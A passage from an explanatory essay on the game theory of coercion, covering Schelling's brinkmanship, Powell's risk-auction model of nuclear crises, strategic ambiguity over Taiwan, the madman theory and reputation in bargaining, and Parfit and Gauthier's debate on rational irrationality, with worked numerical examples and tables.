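Chance can also make a threat smaller. A man who has only a grenade, but wishes he had tear gas, can threaten a modest probability of setting off the grenade. He might want a smaller threat because even a large one can fail if the victim doesn't hear it or can't comply.

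In the earlier example of coercion, the victim's critical risk was 10%, so a 12% chance of punishment is enough to make him comply if he can. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he will defy the threat regardless.

| | Threatener's result if the victim complies | Threatener's result if the victim defies him | Threatener's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | Does not arise | −5 | −5 |
| **Certain punishment** | 10 | −50 | −8 |
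| **12% chance of punishment** | 10 | −10.4 | 3.9 |

Threatening certain punishment is worse for the threatener than making no threat, but threatening a 12% chance of punishment is worth doing. He still has to make that threat believable, because once the victim has refused, even a 12% chance of punishment is worse for him than letting the matter drop.

### Why a risk can be credible when the disaster is not

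Schelling's answer was to start the danger while the victim can still end it. If one of two people in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row.

Rocking the boat can be rational for the threatener because it may get him what he wants. With the payoffs above, suppose he can apply pressure once, at a 1% risk of a disaster that means a loss of 50 for him, and will give up if it fails. Trying is better for him if the chance that the victim then yields is above a threshold of just over 3%. Unlike the original threat, this does not require him to prefer drowning to losing the argument.

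The final decision must also lie partly outside his control. If he could always steady the boat at the last moment, his passenger would know that he would do so, and could sit still. Schelling therefore described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, rather than a cliff edge where one stands and decides whether to jump. Brinkmanship means deliberately stepping onto this slope, where a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to him.

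This kind of threat works only if the risk can be applied in small amounts. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If every speed below sixty were safe and the car were certain to crash at sixty, speeding up would not help the driver. He needs speeds that are dangerous but that he can survive long enough for the hitchhiker to understand and comply.

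The purest form of the tactic would be a box containing a roulette wheel that could set off total war on any spin and that nobody could stop until the other side complied. If the risk were 1% a week, the chance of war within a year would be about 41%. The opponent would gain nothing by testing the nerve of the person who started the wheel, because that person would no longer have a choice.

Schelling thought that crises contain plenty of chance on their own. A radar may give a false alarm, a commander may use delegated authority in a way his president would not, and a decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. If the West sent an armoured column to Berlin, Soviet leaders might believe that Western leaders would do everything possible to avoid a general war and still doubt that they would succeed. He compared the Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each more likely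 to set off a war than the one before. Surviving one crisis would not show that the danger was imaginary, because a real risk of war can pass without a war.

### The contest of risk-taking

If both people in the boat can rock it, each may hope that the other will give in first. Powell (2003) modelled a crisis between nuclear states as this kind of contest in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*. The danger grows until one state backs down or events get out of control.

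Powell defined a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run if it could be sure of prevailing. This is Ellsberg's critical risk, now applied to both sides at once. If w is the state's payoff when it prevails, s its cost when it submits and d its cost when disaster strikes, its resolve is

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

The numerator is the stake, the difference between winning and yielding. The denominator is the difference between winning and disaster.

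Suppose A has 10 at stake and B has 20, and disaster would leave either of them 100 worse off than winning. To win, A would accept up to a 10% risk of disaster and B up to 20%. If both know these figures, A yields at once and no crisis occurs. B would hold out longer than A, so A would gain nothing by taking a risk. The same happens if they know only that B is more resolute.

A real contest requires uncertainty about who is more resolute. If each side in the example is instead equally likely to have 10 or 20 at stake and knows only its own figure, either may hold out in the hope that the other has less to lose by yielding. In the symmetric equilibrium of this simplified game, a side with 10 at stake quits at some point before the accumulated risk reaches about 7.4%. If both have 20 at stake, they continue past that point and face an 11% chance of disaster from there. Overall, the crisis ends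 in disaster between 6% and 7% of the time, although both sides are rational and neither wants it.

Powell compared the contest to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both run the lower bidder's amount of risk, since the danger stops growing when one quits. In his example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose resolve is 10% would accept a 10% risk for a certain victory, but it runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding out a little longer only slightly improves its chance of winning.

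B can be rational and still have this advantage, which comes from caring more about the prize. It would have the same advantage if it cared no more than A but had half as much to lose from disaster. Powell used the idea to define "rogue state" precisely as a state more determined to prevail than others, and so more willing to run risks. The model is also consistent with leaders who hate taking each risk but would hate backing down more.

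In the model, missile defence raises a state's resolve by reducing the damage it expects from a nuclear strike. If A's 100 consists of a gain of 10 from winning and a loss of 90 from a nuclear strike, a defence that halves the expected loss raises A's resolve from 10% to about 18%. A will then press harder in a crisis. Powell found that when an opponent starts out clearly more resolute, a better defence makes it less clear which side is more resolute and makes a nuclear attack more likely. As the defence improves, even the chance that a weapon gets through and hits the defended country rises, until the defence is very effective. This happens even though A knows exactly how well its defence works.

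Greater resolve does not guarantee that a state will win. In an earlier model of bargaining under mutual nuclear threat, Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, found that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. The later auction model suggests one way this could happen. A state that greatly overestimates its opponent gives in immediately, but it may decide to fight the contest out if it learns the truth.

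### How well the theory fits real crises

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the usual test. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Powell cites, concluded that leading American officials thought nuclear war could come without either side deliberately starting one. They accepted some risk of war and consciously manipulated that risk to affect Soviet options. This fits Schelling's account well. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as a dynamic game of chicken with two active sides, because both governments were making such choices as it unfolded.

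Other crises may work differently. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats brinkmanship as one of four models. It argues that which model applies depends on how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how much leaders can control escalation. If they can control it completely, they cannot make a threat that leaves the outcome partly to chance. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear crisis bargaining, is more sceptical and argues that nuclear weapons do not work well as instruments of coercion.

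A shared danger also deters the side that creates it. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, modelled a defender who builds up conventional forces and then decides whether to fight a challenger, knowing that the war might turn nuclear by accident. The danger makes war less attractive to the challenger, so the defender may need fewer troops. But if the challenger mainly doubts that the defender will fight at all, extra nuclear risk weakens the threat because it also makes the defender less willing to fight, and the defender needs more troops to restore it.

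In Schram's model, the risk of a nuclear exchange grows the longer a conventional war lasts, and evenly matched armies fight for longer. If p is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))), where n measures how accident-prone the situation is and α how quickly conventional wars end. With n = 0.4 and α = 1, the chance is about 9% for an even match and 3.5% if one side has a 90% chance of winning. Governments may therefore use overwhelming force to end a war quickly. Schram suggests this is one reason the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution so quickly in 1956, though it could have had other reasons.

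Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, had predicted more restraint by assuming a trade-off between power and risk. In his model, the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less military power the challenger brings to bear. Schram thinks this explains the restraint of India and Pakistan in the Kargil War of 1999, but not the Soviet action in Hungary. The two models differ mainly in whether greater force prolongs the danger or shortens it, which probably varies from war to war.

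### Whether vagueness deters

A government that sends troops to a threatened country creates a danger it may be unable to stop, while one that only declines to say what it would do remains free to choose. Schelling thought that such vagueness could look like a bluff. If an attacker believes that the government would prefer not to fight after an attack, the government's refusal to commit seems to confirm this. The attacker can then proceed in small steps, none of which is worth a war to the government.

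The objection is strongest when the attacker can work out the hidden answer, which is much harder if the secret is a fact about weapons. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove other countries' doubts because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, call this "deterrence by doubt". If an opportunistic attacker would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 40 by attacking an armed one, he will be deterred if he thinks the country is more than 20% likely to be armed.

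In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt about whether a country has weapons can even benefit both countries. A weak country has a strong reason to build weapons if its weakness is bound to be exposed, and less reason if the other country can't tell whether it is armed. But the stronger country sometimes attacks by mistake. It may also attack because it fears that a "crazy" government has the weapons and might share them with terrorists. Doubt about weapons does not deter every attacker, as the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows.

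The best-known test of vagueness about intentions is Taiwan. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains that the United States has kept China and Taiwan guessing about whether its forces would intervene in a war across the Taiwan Strait. The aim is to deter China from attacking, since American forces might intervene, and to deter Taiwan from provoking China, since they might not.

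Deterring China while also restraining Taiwan is hard with ordinary probabilities. If both governments put the chance of American intervention at 50%, anything that raises the figure deters China more and restrains Taiwan less. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* proposes a formal solution based on Ellsberg uncertainty, named after Daniel Ellsberg, in which people cannot settle on a probability. If each government then plans for the case it fears most, China acts as though the Americans would fight and Taiwan as though they would not. In this model, ambiguity deters better than either a promise or neutrality, but only a great power that is sufficiently stronger than its rival can use it. As China approaches American strength in the model, the United States commits itself to keep Taiwan from changing sides.

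Benson, in *Constructing International Security*, likewise finds that ambiguity is sometimes best, because it shifts risk onto the ally and so gives the ally a reason to behave less aggressively. He contrasts this with the prevailing view that strong, well-defined pledges best prevent misperception and war. Yet of 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to allies, only 74 promised to defend the ally no matter what.

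The July 1914 crisis is a familiar argument for clarity. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, did not plainly warn Germany early in the crisis that Britain would fight, and critics have argued that a warning might have restrained Germany. A firm promise might also have encouraged France and Russia to take more risks, which is the danger that ambiguity is meant to reduce. Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn't Working to Deter China on Taiwan* argues that this danger is now minor in Taiwan's case. On that view, China would go to war mainly because it believed it could invade with acceptable losses, whatever Taiwan did, so the United States and its allies should commit to fighting.

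The long absence of a war over Taiwan cannot settle the dispute. China may have held back because it feared American intervention, lacked the means to invade, or had other priorities. Nobody can observe what it would have done if the United States had clearly promised to intervene.

A promise would also have to be more specific than the debate often suggests. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* argues that the United States would need to define which events would trigger a response, especially whether a blockade or pressure short of open war would, and what the response would be. If an American pledge covered an invasion but not a blockade, China's leaders would know they could test it with a blockade.

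## Being taken for irrational: signals and reputations

The argument over Taiwan is about what a government that weighs consequences would do. A target may also doubt that its opponent weighs consequences at all, or weighs them as most people would. Ellsberg's calculation showed that even a small doubt of this kind can make a threat work. In a madman strategy, a leader tries to create that doubt by cultivating a reputation for irrationality.

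### What opponents expect a mad leader to do

Only some kinds of madness give the target of a threat a reason to comply. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus classifies leaders by how their opponents expect them to behave rather than by medical diagnosis.

Some leaders seem to calculate consistently from extreme preferences. Such a leader might think that hundreds of thousands of deaths in a war are a small loss, or that a minor issue is worth any sacrifice. He is still rational in the game theorist's sense, even if most people would call him mad. Other leaders seem at times to stop weighing consequences, for example by ordering an attack in a fit of anger.

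McManus also asks how far the madness extends. A leader may have extreme preferences about one province and ordinary ones about everything else, or may lose his temper only when somebody defies him. She calls this situational madness. Dispositional madness applies to every issue, or can break out without any provocation. She predicts the following effects on a leader's success in coercion:

| | Situational | Dispositional |
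|---|---|---|
| **Extreme preferences** | Helpful | Harmful |
| **Departures from weighing consequences** | Potentially helpful | Harmful |

All four kinds make a threat easier to believe, but they differ in how they affect assurance. In the earlier example, a 15% chance of punishment was enough to make the victim comply, because he would lose 10 by complying and 15 on average by resisting. But if the threatener is also 10% likely to attack a victim who has complied, the victim loses 19 on average by complying and should resist. The threat is as believable as before, but it no longer works because complying protects the victim too little.

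A leader with extreme preferences about everything creates a similar problem without being erratic. His opponents can meet today's demand, but they expect another one tomorrow. If they lose 10 by meeting each demand, they lose as much by meeting ten of them as they would from the attack they are trying to avoid. They may decide to fight at once, before their concessions have made him stronger.

Situational extreme preferences avoid both problems. The opponent believes the threat and believes that the leader will be content once he has what he wants. McManus expects this to work better than a temper that flares under provocation, because an angry leader's response is less certain. If he is 15% likely to punish defiance, he can coerce only victims whose critical risk is 15% or less. A leader who cares so much about one issue that he will almost certainly fight over it can coerce nearly anyone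 who would rather concede than fight.

She illustrates the four kinds with four leaders. In the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, Hitler's opponents at first thought him extreme only about uniting German nationals. Khrushchev over Berlin is her example of situational departures from calculation, Saddam Hussein of extreme preferences about everything, and Muammar al-Qaddafi of departures from calculation at any time. She uses these cases only to check whether the theory is plausible, since other things also affected how each crisis ended. In separate statistical work, she found that a reputation for madness rarely helps in a crisis.

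McManus assumes in the typology that opponents have already formed an opinion of the leader, and leaves open how leaders get such reputations and whether a sane leader can acquire one on purpose. This is difficult for a sane leader because his opponents know he would like them to think he is mad.

### A display that anyone can copy

If 40 of 1,000 threateners are mad and always punish defiance, while the other 960 are sane and never do, a target who knows only these proportions puts the chance of punishment at 4%. If his critical risk is 10%, he resists.

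Now suppose that every mad threatener rants before making his demand. If no sane threatener rants, the target can be certain that a ranter is mad, and he complies. But this gives sane threateners a reason to rant too. If all 960 of them do, the target hears the same rant from everyone, and the chance that any given ranter is mad is again 4%.

If only some sane threateners rant, the display still carries some information. Let s be the share of sane threateners who do. The chance that a ranter is mad is then

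0.04/(0.04 + 0.96s).

This reaches 10% when s is 37.5%, because 360 sane threateners then rant along with the 40 mad ones, so 40 of the 400 who rant are mad. If more than 37.5% of the sane rant, the target should ignore the ranting.

| Share of sane threateners who rant | Chance that a ranter is mad | What the target should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Comply |
| 20% | 17% | Comply |
| 37.5% | 10% | Either |
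| 50% | 7.7% | Resist |
| 100% | 4% | Resist |

If ranting has no drawback, a sane threatener has reason to rant whenever there is any chance that the target will give in, because staying calm reveals that he is sane and gains him nothing. Ranting can therefore persuade the target that a threatener is irrational only if something deters most sane people from doing it.

A penalty for ranting can do that. In the earlier example, the threatener gained 10 if the target complied and lost 5 if he let defiance pass. Suppose that ranting lowers his payoff by 3, perhaps because it embarrasses his allies. Success is worth 15 more to him than failure, so he will rant only if the target is at least 20% likely to give in. The situation settles where 37.5% of sane threateners rant and targets give in to 20% of ranters. If ranting worked more often, more sane threateners would do it, and targets would stop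 believing it.

A sane threatener who rants at that point averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) − 3 = −5, the same as if he had stayed calm. The tactic sometimes works, and those who succeed with it will remember it as a success, but on average the loss of 3 from ranting cancels the gain. Ranting would leave him better off on average only if it were too damaging for most other sane people to copy but not for him, or if the target already thought madness common enough to give in anyway.

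A display of irrationality may be credible because it raises the risk of conflict. Sanchez-Pages, in *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information*, surveys models in which each side privately knows its own strength and wants to look stronger than it is. If the parties could always settle peacefully, with better terms for the strong, weak parties would claim to be strong and get those terms at no risk. Different terms can therefore separate the weak from the strong only if claiming the better terms also raises the chance of a fight. The models are about strength, but the same reasoning applies to madness. If a sane leader could feign madness convincingly without increasing his own danger, any other sane leader could too, and the display would not distinguish the mad from the sane.

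Some displays might be easier for mad people than for sane ones. The man with bloodshot eyes on Schelling's porch got them without planning to, and real anger would have the same advantage if people could not produce it at will. Duration also helps distinguish the mad from the sane. Anyone can be unreasonable for an afternoon, but someone who is only pretending loses more the longer he keeps it up.

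### Paying for a reputation early

Economists first worked out this idea using Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. A chain has a branch in each of several towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one town after another. The chain can fight a newcomer with ruinously low prices or share the market. Fighting costs more than sharing, so a rational chain shares in the last town, where it has no later competitors to deter. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would not deter the last competitor. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters.

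Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, thought this conclusion odd because people often try to look tough early in a series of encounters. They added a small amount of doubt about the players' payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise argued that a firm may rationally fight early entrants at a loss because the reputation it earns deters later ones.

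A little doubt is enough for this, as a simple example shows. Suppose each competitor stays out if the chance of a price war is at least 10%, and some chains enjoy price wars and always fight. In the last town, a competitor stays out only if it thinks the chain is at least 10% likely to be one of these.

With two towns left, a 1% suspicion that the chain enjoys fighting is enough to keep the next competitor out. A rational chain can fight just often enough that a competitor who sees a fight thinks there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys fighting. If 1% of chains really do, then 10% of all chains fight, made up of that 1% and another 9% that are rational. A 10% chance of a fight is just enough to keep out the earlier competitor too. By the same reasoning, a 0.1% suspicion is enough with three towns left. The argument requires only that the chain value keeping out one competitor more than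 it loses in one price war.

In the chain-store example, only the chain store has a reputation to build. Each competitor acts only once, and nobody suspects the competitors of being irrational. Bargainers usually face each other for longer, and either may be the stubborn one.

### When both bargainers may be obstinate

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analysed bargaining in which each side suspects the other of being unable to compromise. Their model includes obstinate types, players who always demand a fixed share and accept nothing less. A rational player can imitate an obstinate type for as long as he likes, but he loses by waiting.

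Suppose a union and an employer are dividing the gains from a new contract, worth 100, and each demands 60. The value of any agreement shrinks by about 1% each day they delay. Either side can end the strike by conceding, which leaves it with 40 and gives the other 60. If both concede at the same moment, they split the gains equally. Both sides know how likely each is to be obstinate.

Each side can compromise here only by conceding, a result Abreu and Gul derive from a fuller game in which both sides can make frequent offers of any size. Suppose the union proposes an equal split. This shows that it is not the type that insists on 60, while the employer may still be obstinate. A rational employer can therefore keep pretending to be obstinate and wait for the union to give in, which a rational union soon does. Making a reasonable offer thus has much the same result as conceding, whatever the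 rules about who can make offers and when.

### How fast each side gives in

If the union waits one more day, it postpones the 40 it could have had by conceding. At 1% a day, it loses about 0.4. If the employer concedes that day, the union gets 60 instead of 40, a gain of 20. The union is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding if the employer's chance of conceding is 0.4/20, or 2% a day.

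The employer's chance has to be exactly that. If it were higher, a rational union would always wait, and if it were lower, the union would give in at once. The same holds the other way round, so each side concedes at 2% a day. In general, if α is the share that a player demands and β the share that the opponent demands, the player concedes at the rate

λ = r(1 − α)/(α + β − 1),

where r is the opponent's discount rate, the rate at which delay reduces the value of an agreement to the opponent. With both demands at 0.6, λ is 0.4r/0.2, or 2r.

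Only rational players ever concede, so each quiet day makes it more likely that the other side is obstinate. If z is the initial chance that a player is obstinate, and he does not concede at the very start, he has run out of rational reasons to hold on by the time

T = −ln(z)/λ.

By then every rational player in his position would have conceded. Suppose the union is 10% likely to be obstinate and the employer 1%. At 2% a day, the union would reach this point after about 115 days and the employer after about 230.

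Those dates cannot both be right. On day 115 the employer would know that the union was obstinate and, if rational, would concede immediately. A rational union that had held out until day 114 would anticipate this and wait one more day to collect the 60. But then the union would not be conceding at 2% a day just before the deadline, so the calculation that produced the deadline would fail. The day by which a rational union would certainly have conceded must therefore also be the day by which a rational employer would have.

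This can happen only if the employer often gives in at the start. Of every 1,000 employers, 10 are obstinate and 990 are rational. If 900 of the rational ones concede at once, 10 of the remaining 100 are obstinate. An employer still holding out is then 10% likely to be obstinate, the same as the union, and the two sides proceed at equal speed. The employer therefore concedes immediately with a probability of 90%. For a rational employer the probability is about 91%, because the 90% is an average that includes the obstinate ones.

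A rational union's expected share is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40, or 58, while a rational employer's is 40. The union expects 18 more than it would get by conceding, although nobody has seen it do anything irrational. It has this advantage only because the employer sees a 10% chance that the union is irrational, while the union sees a 1% chance that the employer is.

### Equal suspicion

If each side is 1% likely to be obstinate, a rational player on either side would have conceded by the same day, so neither has to give in at the start. Each is indifferent between waiting and conceding immediately, which is worth 40, so each expects 40 from the whole contest. Together they expect 80 out of 100, and the strike destroys the other 20.

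The length of the strike gives the same answer. Each side concedes at a rate of 2% a day, so the first concession comes at a combined rate of 4% a day, or after 25 days on average. With a discount rate of 1% a day, the eventual agreement is worth 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of an immediate one. Permanent deadlock is very rare because both sides are obstinate in only one case in 10,000, so nearly all of the loss comes from rational players waiting for each other.

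| Union's chance of being obstinate | Employer's chance | Employer concedes at once | Rational union expects | Rational employer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 58 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 90% | 58 | 40 |
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 40 | 40 |

A side's reputation for stubbornness is the probability the other side assigns to its being stubborn. When both sides make equal demands and are equally patient, only the ratio of their reputations affects the outcome. If a union raises its reputation from 1% to 10% while the employer's stays at 1%, the union's payoff rises from 40 to 58. If the employer also raises its reputation to 10%, each side gets 40, which is less than the 50 each would get by splitting the gains at once.

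If only one side can be obstinate, the other concedes immediately. For example, an employer known to be rational gives in to a union that is even slightly likely to be obstinate, and the union gets 60. In his lecture notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin (2006) contrasts this with the two-sided case, in which neither player wants to reveal that he is rational because that means admitting defeat.

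### Why greedier demands can be weaker

The loss of a fifth depends on the size of the demands. If both sides demanded 80, each could expect only the 20 it would get by conceding, and they would lose the other 60 of the 100 to delay. A player who can choose which obstinate type to imitate therefore has a reason to pick one that demands less.

Suppose that both sides are 1% likely to be obstinate, but the union demands 50 while the employer still demands 60. The employer now loses less by conceding, since it would keep 50, and the union gains only 10 more by winning than by conceding. To keep each other indifferent between conceding and holding out, the union has to concede at a rate of 5% a day and the employer at 4%. At those rates, a rational union would be certain to have conceded sooner than a rational employer would. This makes the union the stronger side, so the employer has to concede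 at the start with a probability of about 60%. A rational union then expects about 46, more than the 40 it expected when it demanded 60.

A bargainer gains more by seeming obstinate about a moderate demand than about a greedy one, but only if a union that insists on half is as plausible as one that insists on 60%. The effect grows as obstinacy becomes rarer. If each side had a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, the employer would concede at once about 94% of the time.

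Abreu and Gul consider the case where each player's suspicion that the other is obstinate shrinks towards zero, at similar rates, and every possible demand is close to one that some obstinate type insists on. Rational players then choose nearly compatible demands and agree almost immediately. A player with discount rate r gets close to s/(r + s) of the pie, where s is the other player's rate. Equally patient players split it in half, and one who is twice as patient as the other gets two-thirds. In this limit, patience decides the division, and neither player gains by seeming slightly more irrational than the other.

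The costly strike therefore depends partly on assuming that 60 is the only demand anyone could be obstinate about. Abreu and Gul found that even with only a few possible demands, delay usually vanishes as irrationality becomes rare. The perfectly symmetric case is an exception. But in real disputes the suspected chance of irrationality may be substantial, and then some delay remains.

The obstinate types are also unusually rigid. If some players demanded 60 but would take 48, a rational opponent could test them with an offer of 48, and the exact rules of bargaining might matter again. Real bargainers may also disagree about how likely each of them is to be obstinate. If each thinks the other is more afraid, both may hold out at the start, each expecting the other to give in.

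In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) tested the model in the laboratory by introducing players with fixed, obstinate demands. Some of the other participants imitated those demands, as the theory predicts, while others opened with demands that accommodated them. A reputation for stubbornness may therefore win more from some opponents than from an equally calculating rival.

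### When pretending raises the risk of war

A strike slightly reduces what the two sides have to divide each day, and either side can end it. In an international crisis, a country that treats a threat as a bluff may find that the threat was real. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) studies rational leaders who imitate crazy ones in such crises.

In their simplest example, country A either keeps the peace or attacks. If it attacks, country B either surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A either accepts an armistice or escalates to total war. The payoffs below are for a case in which A is the stronger country and B gains only slightly more from an armistice than from surrender:

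| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| A attacks, B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| B retaliates, A accepts an armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| B retaliates, A escalates to total war | 0 | 0 |

If everyone knows that both leaders are rational, there is no war. B would retaliate against an attack because A would then accept an armistice, so A does better by keeping the peace.

Now suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A is crazy and would always attack and escalate. If a rational A never attacked, any attack would prove that A was crazy, and B would surrender. A rational A would then want to attack. But if a rational A always attacked, B would still be 99% sure after an attack that A was rational. B would retaliate, and A would regret the attack. So a rational A attacks some of the time.

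B is indifferent between surrendering and retaliating when the chance that an attacker is rational is 1/1.1, or about 91%. This happens if a rational A attacks about 10% of the time, since there are then roughly ten rational attackers for every crazy one. B retaliates about 91% of the time, which leaves A indifferent between attacking and keeping the peace. The chance of war, counting both armistice and total war, is about 10%, ten times the initial 1% suspicion that A is crazy. Over 90% of the wars are between two rational leaders.

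The same reasoning gives the results for other levels of suspicion:

| Chance that A is crazy | A rational A attacks | B retaliates if attacked | Chance of war | Rational A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Always | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 10% of the time | 91% of the time | 10% | 2 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 53% of the time | 91% of the time | 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10% | Always | Never | 0% | 3 | 1 |

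When B's suspicion is between the extremes, A gains nothing on average by pretending, and B loses. A rational A would like to promise never to attack, but B would not believe it. Once B's suspicion passes about 9%, B surrenders to every attack, and pretending becomes profitable for A. In this example, the most dangerous reputation is one just short of that level, where most attacks still meet resistance.

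The danger also depends on how much B gains by fighting back. If an armistice were worth 2 to B and 1 to A, a 1% suspicion that A is crazy would lead to war only 1% of the time. B would resist unless an attacker was at least 50% likely to be crazy, so few sane attackers could pass as crazy.

In Acharya and Grillo's full model, either country may be crazy, and B can make an offer after an attack. A rational leader then has two opposing motives. The reputation motive limits how often he pretends to be crazy, because the pretence becomes less convincing the more often rational leaders use it. The defence motive leads him to refuse some demands he could safely accept in the moment, because conceding readily would encourage the other side to pretend more often. If both leaders are very likely to be rational, each sometimes imitates a crazy one, and neither gains on average.

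A reputation for madness can protect B without B having to do anything, because A may not pretend to be crazy if it suspects that B is. With one set of payoffs in the paper, A gets 0.55 from peace, 0.555 if B makes a generous offer after an attack, and 0.45 if a crazy B imposes its own terms. The possible gain from attacking is so small that a rational A never attacks if B is more than about 5% likely to be crazy.

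McManus objects that models of this kind define madness narrowly and depend on a particular structure of bargaining. In Acharya and Grillo's model, the crazy country always takes the more aggressive action, but it stops once it gets what it demands. In McManus's terms, giving in to it brings peace, as it would with a leader who cares too much about one issue.

The result in the simple example depends on this assumption. Suppose instead that a crazy A would return after B's surrender and take everything B had left. B would then end up with nothing against a crazy A whether it surrendered or retaliated, but against a rational A it would get 1 by surrendering and 1.1 by retaliating. B would therefore do better to retaliate however likely it thought A was to be crazy, and a rational A would have no reason to pretend.

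## Real anger and dispositions that are irrational to act on

In Acharya and Grillo's model, the leaders who gain from seeming crazy are sane, and their opponents often resist because they suspect an act. A leader who really was crazy would not be bluffing. So a calculating person who cannot pretend convincingly might do better to become irrational for a while. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting acts would also be rational. Economists and psychologists have studied the same problem by looking at anger, which can lead ordinary people to carry out threats at a loss to themselves.

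### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

The best-known example is "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The man has already called the police, but they are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes.

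If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. He then says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out and asks for more.

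The robber now has no threat that could make the man open the safe, so he can only flee. He also has less reason to kill a witness who is in no state to write down a number plate. The man, who has no gun, might hurt himself or his children before the drug wears off, but this danger is much smaller than the one he faced before.

A good actor might be able to fake the speech, but torture would probably expose him. The drug removes the man's ability to respond to threats, much as Schelling's absent customer cannot respond to a racketeer.

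The argument that Parfit drew from the case runs as follows:

1. It is rational to acquire a disposition if having it is one's best available option.
2. Temporary madness is the man's best available option, so it is rational for him to take the drug.
3. While he is mad, he will do things that are worse for him than other things he could do at the time.
4. It is irrational to do what one knows to be worse for oneself.
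5. So it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

Parfit accepted the conclusion and called this "rational irrationality". He was defending the Self-interest Theory, which holds that the rational act is the one that will be best for the person who does it. On this theory, it is rational for the man to take the drug even though it will make him act irrationally. Parfit argued that this is no objection to the theory, because the decision to take the drug is a different act from what the man does afterwards. The man cannot avoid acting irrationally at some point, because refusing the drug would also be irrational. Parfit thought any plausible theory of rationality would have to allow for such cases.

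### The case for calling the mad acts rational

In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher Gauthier (1994) rejects the fourth step. He starts from an example adapted from David Hume, in which two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The first farmer's payoff is 5 if he harvests alone, 8 if the two help each other, and 10 if he accepts help and does not return it. He is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once his crops are in, helping his neighbour would take up his time and gain him nothing.

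The neighbour can foresee this and will not help, so the first farmer is left with 5. He could have had 8 if he had been able to sincerely promise to return the favour, but he cannot sincerely promise to do what he knows he will have good reason not to do. If rationality always means choosing what is best from now on, he gets only 5 because he is rational.

Gauthier concludes that people should judge a way of making decisions by all its effects, including the agreements it makes possible. A farmer who keeps his word does better than one who always recalculates, so keeping his word is rational, even on the day when breaking it would be better for him.

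In an earlier exchange about the robbery, Gauthier had agreed that the man should take the drug, but argued that his mad acts were also rational, since they convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changed the story to meet this objection. The robber now sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the mad behaviour does nothing more to convince him. The man then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do only harm, yet they would be rational if every act that comes from a useful disposition is rational. Parfit found that hard to believe.

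In his second example, two people live on a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. He uses the bomb to make the other work as his slave. Neither can deceive the other. The slave makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, and because his master can see this, threatening him becomes pointless and he is free. Then the master forgets this for a moment and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

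Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational, because the man had good reason to acquire the disposition. He later required that the man, when he acts, have reason to believe that acquiring it has made his life go better. Parfit answered that the disposition might have saved the man's life years ago, and so made his life better on the whole. Under Gauthier's revised rule, it would then still be rational for him to ignore the threat and die over a coconut, even with a rescue party already on the beach.

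Gauthier could say instead that a disposition makes an act rational only while having that disposition still benefits the person. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But the farmer could also rationally break his word once the neighbour has finished helping, because being trustworthy no longer benefits him. Gauthier would therefore have to give up the conclusion about promises that he wanted to defend.

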